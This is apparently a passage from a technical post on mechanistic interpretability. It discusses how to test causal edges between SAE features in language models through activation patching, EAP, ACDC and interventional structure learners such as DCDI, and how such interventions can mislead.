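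The control can't separate direct from indirect dependence between features, because shuffling each feature separately destroys both. Passing it therefore shows that two features are related, but not that they remain related once the others are known. The post also cautions that SAE activations aren't Gaussian, that the first step makes the graph depend on raw correlations, and that stability across samples doesn't show that the features are faithful to the model.

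Some of the 302 most stable edges link features into small groups, such as those for possessive pronouns, for forms of "to be", and for "which", "who" and "that" followed by a verb. Many of the smallest groups appear to be near-duplicates of a single feature. Directed methods can't handle duplicates, so someone planning to run NOTEARS or CircuitLasso could use the graph to find and merge them first.

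In earlier work, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped SAE features that often occur together. Some clusters contained features for different meanings of a word, such as the "how" in a greeting and the "how" in "how tough this is". Several of these features were active at once when the meaning was ambiguous. They conclude that researchers can't assume SAE features are independent, especially in small SAEs. This concern applies to *Causal Concept Graphs*, whose SAEs have only 256 features.

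Groups of features can be tested causally even without arrows between the features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also group features that are active together, using only a handful of prompts. Some groups represent concepts, such as a country, and others represent relations, such as "capital city of". The researchers then removed or amplified whole groups inside the language model. Removing a group changed the model's answers predictably, and amplifying a concept and a relation together produced the answer that fit the new combination. These experiments show that the groups influence the output, which no score computed inside a fitted graph can show. However, they don't establish an arrow from one feature to another.

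## Checking proposed edges by intervention

The edges in a graph learned from recordings are proposals, and in most sciences they are hard to test. A biologist can rarely set one protein to a chosen level without disturbing others, and can't observe the same cell both with and without the change. Both are easy in a trained network, whose wiring is also known. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies for this reason, and *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the term "mechanistic interpretability", draws the same contrast with the human brain.

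The network adds no randomness, so running it on an input with and without an intervention gives the exact effect of that intervention on that input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses statistics only to generalize to other inputs and interventions.

### Testing one edge

Suppose a learned graph has an arrow from feature A in an early layer to feature B in a later one. A researcher can test it like this:

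1. Run the model on a sentence and save every activation.
2. Run it again with A changed, for example to its value on a partner sentence, while holding all the other routes from A to B at their saved values.
3. Measure how much B changes.
4. Repeat this on many sentences, and do the same for matched random pairs of features.

Step 2 isolates the direct effect. Suppose A affects B directly with a weight of 0.3, and also through an intermediate feature M, with a weight of 0.8 from A to M and 0.5 from M to B. Raising A by 1 and letting everything else respond raises B by 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, the total effect. With M held at its saved value, B rises by only 0.3. If the weight from M to B were −0.375, the total effect would be zero even though the direct effect would still be 0.3.

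The residual stream connects distant layers by many routes, which makes this separation necessary. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can make the separation by changing A's term only in the copy of the sum that B reads.

Some methods instead compute the total effect and subtract the effects of the indirect routes. David's forum post on circuits of SAE features lists the routes to subtract for four nodes A, B, C and D in consecutive positions. The edge A → D requires subtracting three routes (A → B → D, A → C → D and A → B → C → D), while edges between neighbors require no subtraction.

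Subtraction is exact only if effects are additive. Suppose M is a copy of A, both are 1, and B is the larger of the two. Setting A to 0 while holding M at 1 leaves B at 1, and so does setting M to 0 while holding A at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers B to 0. Each single-edge test shows no effect, although A fully controls B. Because the residual stream carries copies, it is worth testing groups of edges as well as single ones.

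#### The matched control

Almost any disturbance changes something later in the network, so a nonzero effect on B is weak evidence for an edge from A to B. A fair control pair comes from the same two layers, and its source feature is active about as often and as strongly as A and is changed by the same amount. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses this kind of control. It picks candidate features from recordings, intervenes on them, and counts an effect as specific only if matched random features don't produce it.

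Random controls don't catch every error. If the directions of A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 5 units along A's direction also adds 1 unit along C's. A later component that reads only C will respond, and the response will look like an effect of A. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that interventions on a feature cause little of this distortion when feature directions are almost orthogonal. Researchers can therefore check the cosines before they trust an edge.

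#### How many sentences

Asiaee gives a simple bound for an effect scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To estimate its average to within ε with an error probability of δ, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 sentences. Someone who tests 1,000 candidate edges and reports the best ones should divide δ by 1,000, which raises the number to 2,120 per edge. Correcting for a thousand candidates thus takes only about three times as many sentences.

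The bound assumes that the researcher fixes n beforehand. Asiaee also provides intervals that stay valid when the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. One version adapts to the variance of the data, and in most tests it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simple version. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, it needed 102 prompts instead of 1,875 to establish that patching recovers at least 90% of the behavior.

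### Patching and its approximations

Activation patching is the standard intervention on transformers. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it, it takes three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on a prompt without the relevant information, and a patched run that swaps one component's activation between them. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. The usual score is the share recovered:

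$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

Suppose the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupt run. If patching a component in the corrupt run raises this difference to 2, the component recovers 4/5 of the behavior. Path patching tests an edge by applying the same swap to the connection between two components.

#### EAP and EAP-ig

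Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. Seth and colleagues give its score for an edge from u to v as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the clean and corrupt outputs of u, and the last factor is the gradient of the task metric with respect to v's input on the clean run. The score is the change in the source multiplied by the sensitivity at the target.

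EAP fails where the gradient at one point poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Suppose the metric is the smaller of x and 1, with x = 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero. EAP-ig averages the gradient over m steps between the corrupt and the clean value. With five steps, the gradient is 1 at the first (x = 0.6) and zero at the rest, so the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The score approaches 1 with more steps. EAP-ig needs m gradient computations instead of one.

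EAP is also sensitive to details that should be irrelevant. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the names in the prompts for IOI, the name-completion task. EAP returned different circuits, and the circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges.

#### ACDC

ACDC works backward from the output and tests each edge in turn by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted input. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge. The method doesn't use a linear approximation, but the compute it needs grows with the number of edges, and Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 edges between its attention heads and MLP blocks. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract circuits from five models of that size or smaller.

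Because ACDC is greedy, removing one edge early affects which edges it removes later. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, which has no meaning in the model. On IOI, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

#### Which approximation is best

Results from 2025 and 2026 rank the methods differently. EAP-ig has the best average on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. It also nearly matched ACDC on InterpBench, where plain EAP did poorly. But on a copying task in the larger Pythia models, EAP-ig circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-ig ranks each edge separately, so the top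 edges may not form a path from input to output.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the method didn't select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Only the score with just the selected edges kept is relevant to a claim about edges.

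### Graphs of SAE features

The same tools apply to SAE features, which are more numerous but easier to name. The most direct approach is ablation, setting features to zero one at a time and recording what changes in the next layer's features. David's earlier graphs of GPT-2 small's residual stream used this procedure on single prompts. The graphs for "Copyright (C" contained "causal threads", chains of features that keep their meaning from layer to layer. One thread concerned being inside a parenthesis, and another concerned words that begin with C. Like the persistent links that Yin and colleagues found in the same model, these threads do more to confirm that the method works than to explain the computation. Ablating every feature outside the graph destroyed the model's output.

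The sparse feature circuits method of Marks and colleagues replaces the separate ablations with gradients. A node's score is its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and an edge's score is the part of the first feature's contribution that passes through the second. David tried this method on five prompts in GPT-2 small. The top feature before the output matched the model's prediction on only two of them, and the edges leading into those two features didn't explain them. Five prompts are a small sample, and judging whether an edge explains a feature is subjective. But the result is also a warning about edges from a regression, since edges computed from the model's own gradients should be at least as trustworthy.

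David thinks the remedy is a dictionary that spans layers, as in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which explained how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers. The graphs' edges are direct effects by construction, since each weight in the stand-in model connects one feature directly to another. But because attention patterns are frozen, the graphs can't show why a head attends to one word and not another.

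| Method | Score of an edge | Main cost | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | effect of swapping the connection's value | one run per edge and prompt | depends on the value swapped in |
| EAP | change at source × gradient at target | two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | misses edges where the gradient is flat |
| EAP-ig | the same, with an averaged gradient | several gradient steps per prompt | top edges may not connect |
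| ACDC | change in output when the edge is removed | one run per candidate edge | depends on the order of removal |
| Sparse feature circuits | gradients between SAE features | a few backward passes per prompt | edges can be hard to interpret |
| Attribution graphs | activation × weight in a stand-in model | training a large dictionary | frozen attention patterns |

### Structure learning with interventions

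Interventions can also enter the structure learner itself. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, extended the NOTEARS approach in this way. Their method, DCDI, takes one passive dataset and several in which someone has intervened on known variables. If each intervention completely overrides its targets, the score of a graph G is

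$$S(G) = \max_\phi \sum_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{k} \sum_{j \notin I_k} \log f_j(x_j \mid \text{parents of } j) - \lambda|G|,$$

where $I_k$ is the set of variables targeted in dataset k, $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over that dataset, |G| is the number of edges, and small neural networks with weights φ define the densities $f_j$. The score leaves out a variable's equation wherever the researcher overrode it. Everywhere else, the same equation must fit all the datasets.

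Requiring one graph to fit both passive and interventional data reveals the direction of an edge. For example, if A causes B, and both have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, then A → B and B → A fit passive Gaussian data equally well. When an experimenter sets B at random from a distribution with mean 2, A stays at mean 0, as A → B implies. The reversed graph needs the equation A = 0.8B + noise to fit the passive data, but that equation predicts a mean of 1.6 for A after the intervention, so the reversed graph can't fit both datasets. Intervening on A would also reveal the direction.

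Brouillard and colleagues proved that the best-scoring graph is equivalent to the true graph under the given interventions. If the data include a separate intervention on every variable, the best-scoring graph is the true one. They extended the method to interventions that change a variable's equation without cutting its inputs, and to interventions whose targets are unknown. In a neural network, overwriting an activation cuts its inputs, while adding a steering vector leaves them in place. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) calls these hard and soft interventions, and *SCOUT* (2026) uses soft interventions to learn graphs with cycles.

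Activations fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. These include causal sufficiency, a form of faithfulness, and data distributions with finite differential entropy. An activation that is an exact function of other recorded ones violates the entropy condition, and so does an SAE feature that is exactly zero on most inputs. Hidden common causes violate causal sufficiency. If two plural detectors share an unrecorded input, a DAG over the two needs an arrow between them to fit the passive data. But overriding either detector leaves the other unchanged, so no such DAG fits both the passive and the intervention data.

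#### Successors to DCDI

Brouillard and colleagues tested accuracy on graphs of 10 and 20 variables and found that DCDI could run on 100. However, Nazaret, Hong and colleagues (2023) found in *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* that DCDI crashed above 40 variables, because the matrix exponential in its penalty became too small or too large for the computer to represent. Their method, SDCD, first removes edges that don't help prediction, then penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. It handled 4,000 variables in under 2 hours and 45 minutes. In their simulations, it was the only method that improved consistently as they intervened on more variables.

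Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, dispense with the penalty. PACER learns a probability distribution over orderings of the variables and a probability for each edge, so every graph it considers is acyclic. On the protein data that Zheng and colleagues also used, now with interventions, the results were:

| Method | Correct edges | Predicted edges | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
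| DCDI (Gaussian version) | 6 | 40 | 36 |
| SDCD | 9 | 27 | 24 |
| PACER | 10 | 24 | 19 |

The reported recall implies 17 edges in the reference network, so an empty graph would have an SHD of 17 and beat all three. Viñas Torné and colleagues note that the reference is imperfect. On two large gene datasets, a version of the crude sort-by-variance baseline had the lowest rate of missed known interactions of any method they ran, including PACER.

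Experimental results can also constrain W directly. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) took eight known effects among the same proteins, such as one protein activating another, and found that the graph from plain NOTEARS satisfied one of the eight.

#### No known use on activations

No one appears to have published results from running DCDI, SDCD, PACER or a similar learner on neural network activations. The interventions in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* don't count, because they take place inside the fitted graph.

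Collecting the data would take little compute. With 500 samples for each intervened variable, as in SDCD's simulations, 64 features would take 32,000 runs. These learners compare one group of cells with another because nobody can measure the same cell twice. Networks mostly don't have this problem, since a researcher can run the same sentence with and without a change to A and subtract the results. Overwriting each of the 64 features in turn gives all the total effects, and if the effects are roughly linear, a matrix inversion turns them into direct ones. An interventional learner would be most useful for summarizing many noisy or nonlinear effects in a sparse graph. It would also give NOTEARS-style methods a fairer test than passive recordings do.

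### Where interventions mislead

#### Unnatural activations

Patching can put a network in a state that no sentence produces. Setting an activation to zero is the crudest method, since the activation may never be zero otherwise. Researchers also replace the activation with its average or with its value on another input. Seth and colleagues note that the choice of replacement value alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

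The size of the disturbance is just as important. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a pruned version by swapping activations between inputs in both networks. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best pruned version agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A claim that a simplified graph is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the interventions.

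A successful patch can also mislead researchers about which direction carries the information. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Makelov and colleagues in which patching along a feature's supposed direction changed the model's behavior as expected, but activating an orthogonal direction did too.

#### Compensation

When a researcher disables an important component, later ones may compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit do. Researchers have found the same "hydra effect" when they disable whole layers. The total effect then understates what the component normally does. Holding later components at their saved values prevents this compensation, which is another reason to measure direct effects separately. A patch can also activate a normally dormant pathway, and the total effect may then overstate what the component normally does.

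#### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2. They learned which edges to keep by gradient descent, with every other edge set to zero, and then repeated the search with a penalty on edges they had already used. On IOI they found two circuits, each with perfect accuracy:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
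| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 such circuits.

Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge circuit that answers 86.7% of the prompts correctly. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and a head in layer 10 to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong one.

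They conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist and are active in normal operation, but their results support a weaker claim. With circuit 1 removed, the model still contains 1,193 of circuit 2's 1,289 edges, yet it performs no better than guessing. If circuit 2 were an independent mechanism, most of its performance should have survived. An optimizer that can switch about 32,500 edges on or off may also assemble subnetworks that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

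Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a simpler task, in which the model has to copy a word that followed the same five words earlier. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group, and ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits from the same model shared between 37% and 79% of their combined edges on average, and circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models.

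These differences had almost no functional meaning. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference.

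The two studies disagree about how many mechanisms there are, but both show that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. Chen and colleagues searched for differences and set unused edges to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead used values from other inputs, which is closer to normal operation, and found a large common core. Matching one published circuit edge by edge is not the right standard for a learned graph, because a mismatch may only mean that the two methods chose different, equally good circuits.

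#### Stating the assumptions

Patching therefore rests on assumptions, as regression does. Lin and Liu list three: the selected components cover all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel ones, and the chosen metric reflects the behavior of interest. Backup heads cast doubt on the first two. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that justifies it, as economists do. This is a modest demand, and meeting it would be especially helpful for learned graphs, because their arrows look the same whether they come from a regression or an experiment.

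### Ranking by graph, deciding by intervention

There are a billion possible edges between two layers of SAE features, so a learned graph is most useful for choosing which ones to patch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar order within patching, using fast estimates to find candidates and then exact patching to validate them. Deng and colleagues followed this order with their groups of co-active SAE features. For most of the concepts and relations they tested, only a few groups substantially affected the output.

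For a graph of single features, the procedure could be:

1. Write down what an edge is supposed to mean, which inputs it covers, and what would count against it.
2. Merge near-duplicate features, fix the order of computation, and learn the graph several times on different samples. Rank edges by their weight and by how often they reappear.
3. Choose the top 200 edges, 200 matched random pairs, and 200 random pairs that the graph leaves unconnected.
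4. Patch all 600 on new sentences, measuring direct and total effects separately. By Asiaee's simple bound, 600 edges need about 2,020 sentences each, or 1.2 million patched runs for each kind of effect. That is feasible for a small model.
5. Repeat the test with a second kind of replacement value, and patch groups of edges where copies or backups are likely.
6. Keep an edge as causal only if its direct effect clearly exceeds that of the matched pairs under both kinds of replacement. Report the edges that failed, and use the unconnected pairs to estimate how many the graph missed. If even 1% of a billion omitted edges passed, the graph would be missing ten million.
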